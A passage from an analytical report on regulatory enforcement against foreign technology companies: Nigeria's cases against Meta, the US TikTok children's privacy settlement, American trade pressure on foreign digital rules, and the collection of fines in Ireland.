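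The FCCPC also said that Meta had paid for similar breaches in Texas and Europe without threatening to leave: "They obeyed" (TVC News, *Quitting Nigeria does not absolve Meta of liability*). This overstates Meta's compliance, since the company had appealed its European fines and had made similar threats in other regions without carrying them out (Techpoint Africa, *Meta threatened to exit Nigeria over $220m fine*, 2025).

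Meta did not carry out this threat either. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were still running in Nigeria about two months after the payment deadline passed in June 2025. Meta had good reasons to stay. The NDPC counted more than 60 million Nigerians whose data the company handled, and Semafor's *Meta to settle data protection lawsuit with Nigeria* (2025) describes the country as one of Meta's most important markets. But the threat may still have influenced the NDPC, which soon gave up the rule on data transfers.

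### The data protection settlement

The judge in Abuja, James Omotosho, was due to give a decision on 3 October 2025, but that day the two sides told him they were settling. They signed an agreement on 30 October, and on 3 November he adopted it as a consent judgment, a court order whose terms the parties have agreed to.

The NDPC did not publish the terms. The Nigerian newspaper Premium Times later obtained certified copies and compared them with the original orders. allAfrica republished the investigation as *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (2026).

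| What the NDPC ordered in February 2025 | What the agreement of October 2025 contains |
|---|---|
| Pay $32.8 million | The NDPC sets aside its orders, and Meta pays the NDPC's lawyers |
| Get express consent for behavioural advertising (adverts chosen by tracking what people do) | Rely on "an appropriate lawful basis" |
| Get the NDPC's approval before sending data abroad | Have safeguards for transfers |
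| Stop collecting data about people who do not use Meta's services | No specific term |
| Assess how its algorithms affect human rights and democracy | Meet the Act's requirements for impact assessments |
| Link to videos about the dangers of data misuse | No term |

Meta promised to use its "best endeavours" to keep improving its technical and organisational measures, taking account of the Nigeria Data Protection Act. British Columbia's order against Clearview had used similar words but let the commissioner test the company's efforts. The Nigerian wording mostly refers Meta back to duties it already had under the Act, as the data protection lawyer Iliya-Ezekiel Ndatse told Premium Times.

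The NDPC released Meta from all claims over the matters in dispute and agreed not to start new proceedings or issue new orders on them. It later stated that "nothing in this settlement" limits its powers (allAfrica, *NDPC, Meta Launch 2-Year Data Protection Initiative After Regulatory Settlement*, 2026), which is true of future breaches but not of these matters. Ireland's DPC, by contrast, had kept the right to investigate the conduct behind its court case.

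The NDPC may have given up so much for several reasons. Its spokesperson, Itunu Dosekun, said that the regulator wanted "to promote businesses, not to spoil businesses", and preferred correcting problems to collecting fines. The risk of losing in court is at least as plausible an explanation. Meta's main complaint was that the NDPC had denied it a fair hearing, and the two sides settled just as the judge was about to rule.

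A later case suggests that the risk was real. Nigeria's advertising regulator, ARCON, had imposed a 60 billion naira penalty on Facebook Nigeria Operations Limited. In June 2026 the Federal High Court in Lagos struck it down because ARCON had exceeded its powers and breached the company's right to a fair hearing, according to Business Hallmark's *Court voids ARCON’s N60bn penalty against Facebook Nigeria*. The NDPC could not have known this in 2025. Its own procedure may have been better than ARCON's, but the settlement meant that no judge would rule on it.

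### What Meta has paid and changed

The NDPC and Premium Times disagree about what Meta paid. Premium Times found that Meta's only payment under the agreement was for the NDPC's legal fees. Dosekun replied that the regulator had reduced the fine, not cancelled it, and that Meta had paid part of it to the government, with joint projects replacing the rest. The regulator has not disclosed the amount, according to BusinessDay's *Meta penalty slashed as Nigeria opts for reform over revenue*. Both accounts could be true if a second, unpublished agreement exists, but the NDPC has not said that one does. A lawyers' association has threatened to sue, arguing that the NDPC had no power to compromise the fine.

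The NDPC's June 2026 statement does not clear this up. It says Meta agreed to support a two-year programme of public awareness work, training and research, but does not mention a payment. Meta had already run privacy campaigns on Facebook with the regulator in January and February, and the two were working on translations of the Act into local languages. These projects may help people understand their rights, but they do not change what Meta does with people's data. Ndatse saw "no strong evidence of a noticeable shift" in how the company treats Nigerians' data.

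There is no official statement that Meta has paid the FCCPC's much larger penalty. In August 2025 the FCCPC told Techpoint Africa that it had no update. More than a year later Meta, which had lost its first appeal, was trying to negotiate an out-of-court settlement, according to Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026). The FCCPC has not announced any change to WhatsApp's privacy policy in Nigeria either.

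Nigerian users have also taken Meta to court themselves. On 25 September 2026 a Lagos judge ruled for a civil society group and five individuals, holding that Meta had profiled them for advertising without a lawful basis and had sent their data abroad without authority. The NDPC had softened its orders on both subjects. Meta argued that its terms of service made the profiling part of its contract with users, but the judge said accepting general terms was not enough. Rijo (2026), in *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000*, notes that the award was a thousandth of the general damages the applicants had sought. The judge also gave Meta eight weeks to file an affidavit showing that its Nigerian operations complied with the Act.

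Meta can appeal, and another Nigerian court dismissed a $25 million privacy claim the same month for lack of evidence (Agbo, *Court dismisses $25 million privacy suit against Meta in Delta*, 2026). Still, the Lagos applicants won a finding of breach that the NDPC had abandoned, and its agreement could not waive their right to sue.

### Why Nigeria got further than some richer states

Three Nigerian regulators imposed penalties on Meta worth about $290 million. A court has cancelled one, the NDPC has given up most or all of another, and Meta is negotiating over the third. Nigeria therefore has no confirmed financial success to compare with those of richer countries.

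The FCCPC did better than several other regulators in one respect, because it obtained a ruling that a very large penalty was lawful, and the penalised company took part in the proceedings and stayed in the country. Australia's privacy regulator stopped pursuing Clearview without learning whether the company had complied, and Italy's lost its power over OpenAI before any court had considered the alleged breaches.

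This is largely because Meta had a business to protect in Nigeria, where it has tens of millions of users and a local subsidiary. Clearview had no such business in Australia. A country's wealth matters less in such a case than what the company would lose by leaving, and Nigeria is a large market by number of users even though many of them are poor.

Nigerian law also helped the FCCPC. It allowed a penalty of $220 million, hundreds of times the maximum that X faced in Australia for its unanswered questions. The FCCPC could also treat one privacy policy as a breach of both privacy and competition rules, and it did not have to hand the case to a lead regulator in another country.

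The FCCPC's choices probably also made some difference. It rejected Meta's first offer and gave the company enough opportunity to respond that its procedure survived the appeal. Ogunyemi, an analyst quoted by African Business, thought that heavy fines and "unusually strict remedial orders" might look excessive from a country whose regulators were still developing. That criticism fits the NDPC better, which kept neither its demand for a say over every transfer of data abroad nor its demand for an assessment of Meta's effect on democracy.

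These advantages have limits. Meta wants to stay in Nigeria, so it has reason to appeal and negotiate, but not to pay before it has run out of appeals. The government could threaten to suspend Meta's services, as Techpoint Africa suggested, but a suspension would also hurt Nigerian users and businesses. Nigeria blocked Twitter in 2021, and Premium Times notes that the government has never disclosed the deal it said it had made with the company.

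In July 2026 the FCCPC announced a new investigation of Meta, Google's parent Alphabet, and X over their use of news content, after a directive from Nigeria's president (Ncube, *Nigeria Media Probe Targets Google, Meta, X Over Pay*, 2026). The investigation gives Meta another reason to want good relations with the regulator, but it may also make it easier for the company to argue that politics is driving the cases.

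### The US case against ByteDance

The United States had far more power over TikTok than Nigeria had over Meta. TikTok had an American company and a huge American audience, and a 2024 law could ban it unless ByteDance gave up control of the US business.

The children's privacy case dates back to 2019, when TikTok paid $5.7 million to settle claims that it had collected information about children under 13 without their parents' consent, in breach of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (Claims Journal, *TikTok Sued by U.S. for Allegedly Breaking Children’s Privacy Law*, 2024). A consent decree, a court order agreed by both sides, bound TikTok's predecessor, Musical.ly. In August 2024 the Justice Department sued TikTok and ByteDance on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), alleging that they had let millions of children open accounts without permission and had failed to delete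 the children's data when parents asked.

The government wanted civil penalties and a permanent injunction against future breaches. The law allowed penalties of up to $51,744 per violation per day, according to the FTC's announcement, reprinted by Westwood Minute (2024).

On 21 August 2026 the Justice Department announced that it would dismiss the case. This was a settlement, because TikTok had agreed to pay $400 million, though MLex reported it as a dropped suit in its headline (*US drops suit against TikTok claiming COPPA violations*, 2026). The company did not admit wrongdoing. It was to pay $300 million immediately and the other $100 million once a court had cancelled the Musical.ly decree (Security Systems News, *DOJ announces $400M TikTok settlement over children's privacy allegations*).

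The department called this one of the largest recoveries ever in a case under the Act, and it is 70 times what TikTok paid in 2019. It is still a small fraction of the theoretical maximum. The government had alleged millions of underage accounts, and at $51,744 per violation, the amount would cover only about 7,700 violations. But courts rarely award close to the maximum, and few companies would settle if the regulator insisted on it.

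The terms on conduct are much weaker. The Justice Department did not specify any action against TikTok apart from the payment, according to *TikTok to pay $400m to settle US children's privacy case* (Sasipornkarn, 2026). The government had sued for a new injunction, but it agreed to end the case without announcing one and to give up the old decree.

The Justice Department explained the settlement by saying that TikTok had "undergone significant changes to its ownership, management, compliance functions" and privacy practices since the suit began (Axios, *DOJ, TikTok settle for $400 million in children's privacy suit*, 2026). ByteDance had transferred parts of its US operations to American investors several months before the settlement, but it did so in response to national security concerns, not because of the privacy case.

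It is reasonable to review an old court order when a company changes owners, because the new investors did not commit the earlier breaches. But children need the same protection whoever owns TikTok, and ByteDance had transferred only parts of the app's US business. By contrast, Australia's eSafety regulator had insisted that X take over Twitter's duty to answer the regulator's questions.

Federal law forbids TikTok from collecting young children's data without their parents' consent, with or without the decree. Such decrees usually add duties to keep records and report to the government, which make new breaches easier to find. The complaint relied on TikTok's failure to change its practices after the 2019 settlement. Without a decree, the government may have less information to start from if the company breaks the law again.

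The government also has a financial reason to want a court to remove a restriction on TikTok, because it receives its last $100 million only if that happens. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward called the settlement "a major victory for American children and parents", in a statement quoted by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *TikTok reaches $400 million settlement with US Justice Department over children's privacy* (2026). The settlement may well be a major victory for the Treasury, but whether it helps children depends on changes inside TikTok that the department has described only in general terms.

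The settlement still needed court approval when the parties announced it, according to Claims Journal's *TikTok to Pay $400 Million to Settle DOJ Child Privacy Case* (2026). No official source is known to have confirmed that TikTok has paid the full $400 million.

### What each regulator gained

| Case | Money | Conduct | Precedent | What the regulator gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland's DPC and X | None | X stopped using 12 weeks of data and agreed to delete it | First use of the urgent court power against a platform, but no ruling | Only its application for a court order |
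| Nigeria's NDPC and Meta | Legal fees, plus an undisclosed sum according to the NDPC | General promises and an awareness programme | None | Its fine, its orders and any new case on the same matters |
| Nigeria's FCCPC and Meta (not yet settled) | No payment of the $220 million confirmed | No change confirmed | A tribunal ruling that upheld its powers and its findings | Nothing so far |
| US Justice Department and TikTok | $400 million agreed, $100 million of it conditional | No new duties announced | None | Its lawsuit and, if a court agrees, the 2019 decree |

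The size of the payment is a poor guide to how well a regulator did. The United States got by far the most money but no announced change in conduct. Ireland got no money, but it stopped the data processing it had challenged and kept its power to investigate. Nigeria's NDPC did worst, because it gave up specific orders in exchange for promises to do largely what the law already requires.

These outcomes do not match the regulators' power to compel. The Justice Department was better placed than almost any regulator to enforce an injunction against a foreign company, yet it settled with TikTok for money. That choice seems to reflect what it wanted from the case more than weakness. Weakness better explains the NDPC's settlement, since it faced a legal challenge it might have lost and a threat to close services that millions of Nigerians use.

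The timing of a settlement affects what the regulator can keep. The NDPC settled before the judge ruled, so it has no decision to rely on when it next investigates a foreign platform. eSafety agreed its penalty with X only after winning two rulings, which remain useful. The FCCPC also has a ruling in its favour as it negotiates with Meta. It could accept less than $220 million and still get a good result if Meta changed its privacy policy and the tribunal's ruling stood. If it agreed to have the ruling set aside, as the NDPC did with its own orders, it would lose its only certain gain.

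## Pressure from the firm's home government

Nothing in the public record links the dropped cases in the earlier sections to pressure from the firm's home government. Several ended before the United States began its current campaign against foreign technology rules. Australia's regulators stopped pursuing their cases over Clearview and the Wakeley posts in 2024, and Britain's CMA closed its app store cases that August, five months before Donald Trump returned to the presidency.

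American pressure is easier to suspect in two later outcomes, the CMA's March 2025 decision on Microsoft and OpenAI and the Nigerian privacy regulator's settlement with Meta that October. But the limits of merger law and the risk of losing in court explain these outcomes at least as well, and neither regulator cited American pressure.

American pressure succeeded against a Canadian tax and, at least for a time, against a British demand for encrypted data. Neither was a regulator's case against a firm that had broken the law. The EU has kept fining American companies despite repeated tariff threats.

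### American measures since 2025

In a February 2025 memorandum, *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (White House, 2025), Trump said the United States would respond with tariffs and other measures if a foreign government imposed on American companies a fine, tax or other burden that was "discriminatory, disproportionate, or designed to transfer significant funds" to itself or its favoured firms. He also ordered officials to create a process for American businesses to report foreign rules that harm them, which would give companies under investigation abroad an official way to ask Washington for help.

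The main legal tool is section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. It lets the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), headed by Jamieson Greer, investigate a foreign practice and impose tariffs if it finds that the practice is unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens American commerce. Section 301 became more important in 2026, after the US Supreme Court struck down Trump's biggest tariffs. Trump can threaten a tariff in a single post, but imposing one under section 301 is slow because USTR must first consult the other government and hear public comments. The tariff on Brazil took a year.

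The Federal Trade Commission put pressure on companies rather than governments. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to more than a dozen technology companies on 21 August 2025 (Ridgway, Simon and colleagues, 2025, *FTC Chair Warns Tech Firms*). In the letter, which the FTC published, Ferguson criticised Britain's Online Safety Act and the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates how platforms deal with illegal content. He warned that a company might break American consumer law if it censored Americans or weakened their encryption to satisfy a foreign government. For example, a firm that promises secure messaging but secretly weakens it at another country's request may be deceiving its customers.

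Ferguson complained that firms may apply one country's rules to everybody because a single policy is simpler to run. He did not tell companies to disobey foreign laws in the countries that made them. On that reasoning, he could object if X deleted the Wakeley video worldwide on Australia's orders, but not if X hid it only from Australians. The letter is only a warning. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit points out that the earlier FTC cases Ferguson cited did not involve companies that had weakened security because a government required it.

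The State Department has used visa restrictions against individuals. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced restrictions on foreigners he considered responsible for censoring Americans. In July, citing censorship and the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro, he revoked the visa of Alexandre de Moraes, the Brazilian Supreme Court judge who had suspended X. In December the department barred five Europeans, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act. The other four worked for groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. None of the five could decide a case against an American company, so the bans could affect enforcement only by making serving officials more cautious.

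Washington has also included terms on digital rules in trade deals. Greer said the July 2025 agreement with the EU had "language about no discrimination against US digital actors", according to Bloomberg Government's *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025). South Korea made a similar promise that November in a joint fact sheet that mentions online platform regulation.

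A regulator that has promised not to discriminate against American companies can still fine one for breaking a rule that applies to everyone. The dispute is over which rules actually apply to everyone. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms treat competitors and customers, selects companies mainly by size, but most of those it covers are American. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, sees the law as targeting America's most competitive companies.

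American enforcement weakens his argument somewhat. Echikson (2026) notes in *US Courts Emerge as Tech's Sheriff* that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay 47 American states up to $17.1 billion over child safety. Like European regulators, American states evidently think these companies have done something wrong, though that does not prove that Europe treats its own firms the same way.

### Canada's tax and Britain's demand to Apple

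Canada's digital services tax applied to revenue that large technology companies earned from Canadians. In late June 2025, just before the first payments were due, Trump said he was ending all trade talks with Canada because of the tax. Canada withdrew it within days, after Trump and Prime Minister Mark Carney spoke by phone, according to the Canadian Press's *Canada rescinds digital services tax to resume negotiations with U.S* (2025).

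The Canadian government confirmed that it was rescinding its digital services tax to support the trade negotiations (Department of Finance Canada, *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations*, 2025). It stopped collecting the payments due on 30 June and promised a law to repeal the tax (CSCB, *Canada rescinds digital services tax*, 2025). In return, Trump agreed to resume talks with the aim of reaching a deal by 21 July.

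Canada could act so quickly because ministers controlled the tax. Carney could not have made the same offer about British Columbia's case against Clearview, which was up to a provincial commissioner and the courts. The concession did not protect Canada for long. Trump imposed new tariffs on the country in July 2026, according to USTR's list of press releases.

Threats have not always worked, even on taxes. France has taxed large technology companies at 3% of their French revenue since 2019, and in June 2026 Trump was still demanding that it stop, this time threatening a 100% tariff on French wine. Later that month he extended the threat to every country with such a tax (Stan, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*).

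Britain's dispute with Apple is closer to an enforcement case because it concerned a legal demand to one company. The British government wanted Apple to give law enforcement access to users' encrypted cloud data. In August 2025 the US Director of National Intelligence announced that the United States had persuaded Britain to drop the demand. The United States was taking credit for the result, and Britain does not normally confirm that such demands exist. Press reports in October described a new demand limited to British users. If they are right, American pressure narrowed the demand without ending it.

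### South Korea's unfinished fines and platform bill

In October 2023 South Korea's communications regulator announced plans to fine Google 47.5 billion won and Apple 20.5 billion won, together about $50 million, for making app developers use their payment systems. Two years later it had not finalised the fines. The delay alone proves little about American influence. It is consistent with Korea being afraid of provoking Washington, but it had already lasted 15 months when Trump took office. The regulator was also short of commissioners for much of the time because of a political fight over appointments, and in October 2025 a new body replaced it.

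In December 2023 the Korea Fair Trade Commission, the country's competition authority, proposed a law for the largest platforms that would identify dominant companies in advance and ban them from certain practices. Korean technology firms and the US Chamber of Commerce both objected. In September 2024 the authority gave up advance identification and chose to amend the existing competition law instead. Lawmakers continued to propose stricter bills, which stalled in 2025 while South Korea was negotiating over American tariffs.

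Pressure from the home government explains the stalled bills better than it explains the unfinished fines, since the joint fact sheet covers platform regulation. But the authority's most important retreat came before the tariff talks, and Korean companies had their own reasons to oppose the law.

Greer was not satisfied with what Korea had conceded. In April 2026 he told Congress that he was "holding their feet to the fire" over the promise not to discriminate, and that section 301 was available if needed (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, *Jamieson Greer on Not Getting Fooled by Discriminatory EU Tech Regulations*, 2026). He also hoped for "outcomes" on digital rules from Australia and the EU (The Korea Times, 2026). In May 2026 Australia's eSafety regulator obtained its agreed penalty against X.

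### A tariff on Brazil

The United States carried out its threat against Brazil. USTR (2026) determined on 1 June that Brazilian practices in six areas, including the treatment of social media companies, were unreasonable and burdened American commerce. Brazilian courts had secretly ordered American platforms to remove political posts and suspend accounts belonging to US residents, sometimes worldwide. If a company refused, the courts could fine it, restrict its access to its money in Brazil or shut down its site.

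Brazil barred X from August to October 2024, according to Crowell & Moring's *USTR finds certain Brazilian practices in six issue areas actionable* (2026). The court let X return after the company paid its fines and appointed a legal representative in the country, so Brazil had won that dispute nine months before USTR opened its investigation in July 2025.

On 15 July 2026 the USTR imposed a 25% tariff on certain Brazilian goods (USTR, 2026). Greer said a year of extensive negotiations had not resolved the American concerns, so Brazil had evidently not conceded enough to avoid the tariff. It is impossible to say how much of the tariff was a response to the court orders, because the United States had other complaints, ranging from ethanol to illegal deforestation. Brazil's president also could not cancel a court order in exchange for a lower tariff.

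The case shows how a dispute with one technology company can become expensive for unrelated businesses. Yan Guangpu, an anti-dumping specialist quoted in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (Feng, 2026), made the same point about Europe, where Section 301 tariffs would mostly hurt exporters with no connection to technology. Those exporters would then have a reason to lobby their own government for a softer approach to American platforms.

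### The EU's fines on X and Google

The EU has had the most opportunities to give way. It fined American technology companies at least four times after Trump's memorandum.

| Date | What the EU did | American pressure |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million | Trump had signed his memorandum two months earlier |
| September 2025 | Fined Google €2.95 billion over online advertising | Trump threatened a section 301 investigation |
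| December 2025 | Fined X €120 million | USTR named European companies that could face retaliation |
| July 2026 | Fined Google €890 million | Trump announced a section 301 investigation and predicted a "substantial" tariff |

The April fines were the first under the Digital Markets Act, according to The Next Web's *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*. After the September fine, Trump threatened the EU with a Section 301 case, as Fortnam (2025) reported in *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*. Three months later, the EU fined X in a Digital Services Act case that was partly about its paid blue ticks, which the Commission thought misled users.

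Greer said he was disappointed that the EU had not softened its enforcement after the trade deal. European officials replied that they were only applying existing rules, according to Semafor's *US ‘disappointed’ with EU over Big Tech treatment* (2025). USTR then threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies. It named several that had enjoyed access to the American market, including the software company SAP and the AI developer Mistral, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. CEPA's *USTR bares its claws on euro tech rules* quoted USTR's warning that it would take a similar approach to other countries that adopted "an EU-style strategy".

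In April 2026 Greer said the two sides were discussing the Digital Markets Act "really for the first time ever", according to ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026). The Commission still fined Google on 23 July. The fine was for favouring its own services in search results and stopping app developers from telling users about cheaper offers elsewhere, according to Law360's *Google Fined €890M By EU For Restricting Competition*. The Commission gave Google 60 days to comply or face further fines, Feng reported.

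Greer responded that "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire" (USTR, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty*, 2026). The next day, Trump said that the penalties against American companies "will be entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026).

The investigation Trump announced may never have started. USTR's list of press releases up to 19 November includes no investigation of EU digital rules, although it includes new section 301 investigations of Vietnam and Germany on other subjects. None of the titles mentions a reversal of the Google fine. In October Greer issued a statement on the status of the "U.S.-EU Détente", so the two governments may have reached some understanding after the summer.

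These fines show that threats did not make the EU drop the cases, but the threats may have affected the timing or size of the fines. The Commission is unusually exposed to such pressure because it both enforces the EU's digital competition rules and negotiates its trade deals. In September 2025 MLex reported that the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had held up the Google advertising fine during tariff talks. The Commission imposed that fine days after the report. The €890 million fine was also well under 1% of the annual turnover of Google's parent company, while the Digital Markets Act allows up to 10%. But a low fine is weak evidence of political restraint, since the maximum is meant for the worst breaches.

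Pressure may influence future rules more than open cases. When the EU fined X, its officials pointed out that they had begun to delay or ease some forthcoming regulations. Washington had demanded less regulation, but CEPA also describes broad agreement in Brussels that regulation was not helping innovation. The EU might therefore have eased the rules without any threat from Trump.

Court rulings in a firm's home country can also affect a foreign regulator's decision. After fining Google in September 2025 in the online advertising case, the Commission considered ordering it to sell part of its advertising business. In September 2026 an American judge refused to order a similar sale in the US government's own case against Google. Echikson writes that the Commission had been weighing a break-up until that ruling, and that it would be difficult to separate a global advertising auction only in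 Europe. If the Commission now accepts a weaker remedy, the American ruling would explain the decision at least as well as the tariff threats would.

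## Which explanations fit the cases

American pressure was strongest in several cases that ended in fines, and weak or absent in most of the cases that regulators dropped. Similar comparisons can test the other explanations. The table lists 18 outcomes from the earlier sections.

| Case | Remedy sought | Local assets or staff | How it ended | Reason stated for stopping | Explanation that fits best |
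|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview, Australia | Stop collecting faces, delete them | None known | No further action | Resources, other investigations | Breach hard to prove, no power to compel |
| Clearview, British Columbia | Best efforts to do the same | None known | Regulator won twice, firm wants a third hearing | Not dropped | An order the regulator could check |
| Clearview, Britain | Fine, deletion | None known | Appeal pending | Not dropped | A bad precedent to overturn |
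| Clearview, four EU states | Fines, deletion | None known | No payment reported | Not dropped | No power to compel |
| X, Wakeley posts | Worldwide removal | Many users, assets unclear | Discontinuance | "Multiple considerations", including other cases | Litigation risk |
| X, questionnaire | Answers, penalty | Many users, assets unclear | Agreed penalty | Not dropped | Breach easy to prove |
| Suicide forum, Britain | Protect British users, fine | None known | Geoblock, fine unpaid | No legal route left | Limited legal reach, no power to compel payment |
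| 4chan, Britain | Age checks, risk assessment, fines | None, by its own account | Fines unpaid, case open | Not dropped | No power to compel |
| OpenAI, Italy | Fine, media campaign | Irish company, guarantee for the fine | Annulment | Not dropped | Wrong national authority |
| Meta AI, Italy | Suspend WhatsApp terms | Italian subsidiary | Transfer to the European Commission | Lost jurisdiction | Wrong authority once the Commission stepped in |
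| Microsoft and Inflection, EU | Merger review | Yes | No decision | States withdrew their requests | Legal reach |
| Microsoft and OpenAI, Britain | Merger review | Yes | No power to review | No increase in control | Legal reach |
| Apple and Google app stores, Britain | Choice of payment system | Yes | Closure | Administrative priority | Resources, stronger powers on the way |
| X's Grok, Ireland | Stop training on posts | Irish subsidiary | Undertaking | X agreed to stop | Power to compel |
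| Meta, Nigeria's NDPC | Fine, new data rules | Nigerian subsidiary | Orders set aside by consent | Correction preferred to fines | Litigation risk |
| Meta, Nigeria's FCCPC | Penalty, new privacy policy | Nigerian subsidiary | Upheld, payment unconfirmed | Not dropped | A local business to protect |
| TikTok, United States | Penalties, injunction | American company | $400 million settlement | New owners and practices | Regulator settled for money |
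| Google, EU, July 2026 | Fine, change of conduct | Yes | €890 million fine | Not dropped | Power to compel, despite American threats |

The regulator chose to stop while the firm could carry on as before in only three of these cases: Clearview in Australia, the Wakeley posts and the app stores. Each has a different explanation. In the other disappointing cases, the regulator lost, settled, had no power to act, or won but could not collect.

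The five explanations also do not explain some of the outcomes. EU law applied to OpenAI and Meta, but the Italian authorities lost the right to enforce it. The US Justice Department had an applicable law, enough staff and an American company to sue, but it accepted a payment without announcing any new duties for TikTok.

### The same firm under different regulators

No regulator outside the United States could compel Clearview to obey, so a lack of power cannot explain why only Australia's stopped pursuing the company. The regulators differed in how much work they still had to do. Australia's would have had to prove the breach again in court, while the Dutch decision was already final and took little effort to keep in force. Compliance with British Columbia's order was easier to check.

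Meta's two disputes in Nigeria allow a closer comparison, because the company had the same subsidiary, users and home government in both. The FCCPC won before a tribunal, while the NDPC settled before a judge ruled. The NDPC's greater risk of losing can explain that difference, while Meta's local assets and American pressure cannot easily do so.

The effect of legal reach is easiest to isolate in the Inflection deal, because Microsoft had plenty of assets in the EU, Germany and Britain, and only their merger laws differed.

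### The same regulator with different remedies

Australia's eSafety failed when it asked X to hide posts worldwide but succeeded when it asked X to answer questions. Italy's Garante used an emergency order to get ChatGPT changed within weeks, but its later fine did not stand. The suicide forum ignored Ofcom's fine but repaired its geoblock when Ofcom was close to applying to a court. In each case the firm and the regulator stayed the same while the remedy changed, so the choice of remedy probably affected the outcome.

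X and TikTok both had subsidiaries in Ireland, but they responded differently to enforcement there. X agreed within days to stop training Grok on a set of posts. TikTok fought a much more expensive order, described in the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). In April 2025 the regulator found that TikTok was unlawfully letting staff in China view European users' data remotely. It fined the company €530 million and gave it six months to comply or suspend the transfers.

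TikTok told the High Court that complying would mean relocating thousands of staff and spending billions of dollars, and that it could not undo those steps if it later won. In November 2025, the court put the orders on hold until the appeal, on condition that TikTok tell users more about the transfers and try to have the appeal heard quickly. In December, the Supreme Court agreed to hear the regulator's challenge to the delay.

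X and TikTok were both answerable to an Irish court because each had a subsidiary in Ireland. But X gave up 12 weeks of posts, while TikTok would have had to rearrange its workforce. The more burdensome a remedy is for the firm, the longer a regulator should expect to wait for it, even when the regulator has full power to compel the firm to comply.

### Fines imposed and fines collected

Many of the largest technology companies run their European business from Ireland, so Irish fine figures show what happens when a firm does have local assets. The Data Protection Commission, the Irish regulator, publishes the status of each fine in *Fines*. On 20 April 2026, the fines totalled €4.04 billion, of which the regulator had collected about €20 million, or 0.5%.

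| Status in April 2026 | Entries on the list | Amount | Part owed or paid by foreign-owned technology firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under appeal | 12 | €4,018.1 million | 11 entries, €4,017.5 million |
| Collected | 21 | €20.1 million | 2 entries, €17.45 million |
| Awaiting court confirmation | 2 | €0.13 million | None |

Pending appeals account for almost the whole gap between fines imposed and fines collected. Under Irish law, a fine isn't payable until a court confirms it, and the regulator can't collect while an appeal is pending. Only €127,500 was neither collected nor under appeal, all of it in fines against a university and a county council. The list shows no technology firm refusing to pay a court-confirmed fine. Meta paid €17 million and Twitter €450,000, while Meta, WhatsApp, TikTok and LinkedIn have appealed against all the larger fines.

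One would expect this pattern from the rules on foreign penalties. Clearview and 4chan can ignore a fine, but Meta has to contest one in court.

An appeal can delay payment for years. WhatsApp's €225 million fine from August 2021 was still listed as pending nearly five years later. Meta persuaded the High Court to pause one of its appeals until the EU's courts had ruled in a WhatsApp case, but the Data Protection Commission had the pause overturned in May 2025. In LinkedIn's appeal, the High Court agreed to decide first what kind of appeal Irish law allows against such a fine.

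Newer fines are following the same pattern. By September 2026 Ireland had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million (The Irish Times, *Why it may take years for Google to pay*, 2026). Two months later Google challenged a €403 million fine in court over its use of location data (The Irish Times, *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data*, 2026).

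These firms are fighting over more than the fines. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that the largest GDPR fines concern international data transfers and consent to advertising, not security breaches. A company can fix a security fault and carry on as before, but if it accepts a ruling against its advertising or data transfers, it may have to change how it earns money.

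DLA Piper counted €7.1 billion in fines across Europe by January 2026. PPC Land's *Eight years of GDPR* (2026) estimates that courts have annulled, or firms are contesting, 40% of that total. The estimate must be too low, because Ireland's pending fines alone make up 57% of the total, and adding Amazon's annulled fine in Luxembourg brings the share to about two-thirds.

Foreign firms are not the only ones that avoid paying fines. According to an older count reported by CPO Magazine, 74% of the fines Britain's ICO had issued since the start of 2020 remained unpaid. The problem was worse among smaller companies, including senders of spam texts and calls, which drew out their appeals or refused to pay. A fine against a British company is not much easier to collect if the company has few assets to seize.

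### Budgets and specialist staff

Regulators often say they lack resources, and their workloads support the complaint. Ireland's authority received €29.12 million in 2025, about €1 million more than in 2024, and ended the year with 295 staff. New cases rose by 45% to 16,160, while concluded cases rose by only 12%.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked for €10 million more in the 2026 budget, and the government promised €3 million. In its request, the authority compared itself with the European Commission, which had 270 staff and €55 million for the Digital Services Act alone. The Irish authority had a similar workforce and roughly half the money for all its work, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission sought €10m budget increase to beef up staff numbers* (2025). Because it was asking for more money, it had reason to choose a comparison that made it look underfunded.

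Investigations can take years before appeals begin. In November 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) fined the company behind the dating app Tinder €11 million, in an inquiry it had opened in January 2020.

Smaller authorities may not have the right specialists. Portugal's data protection authority had a record 36 staff at the end of 2025. That year it opened 88 proceedings that could lead to a penalty but imposed only two fines, totalling €47,000. PPC Land's *Portugal's data watchdog issued just 2 fines in all of 2025* (2026) reports that the authority blamed a shortage of staff, too few people who knew the penalty procedure, and a process that still runs on paper. It spent only €2.6 million of its initial €3.7 million budget, so more money alone would not have solved the problem.

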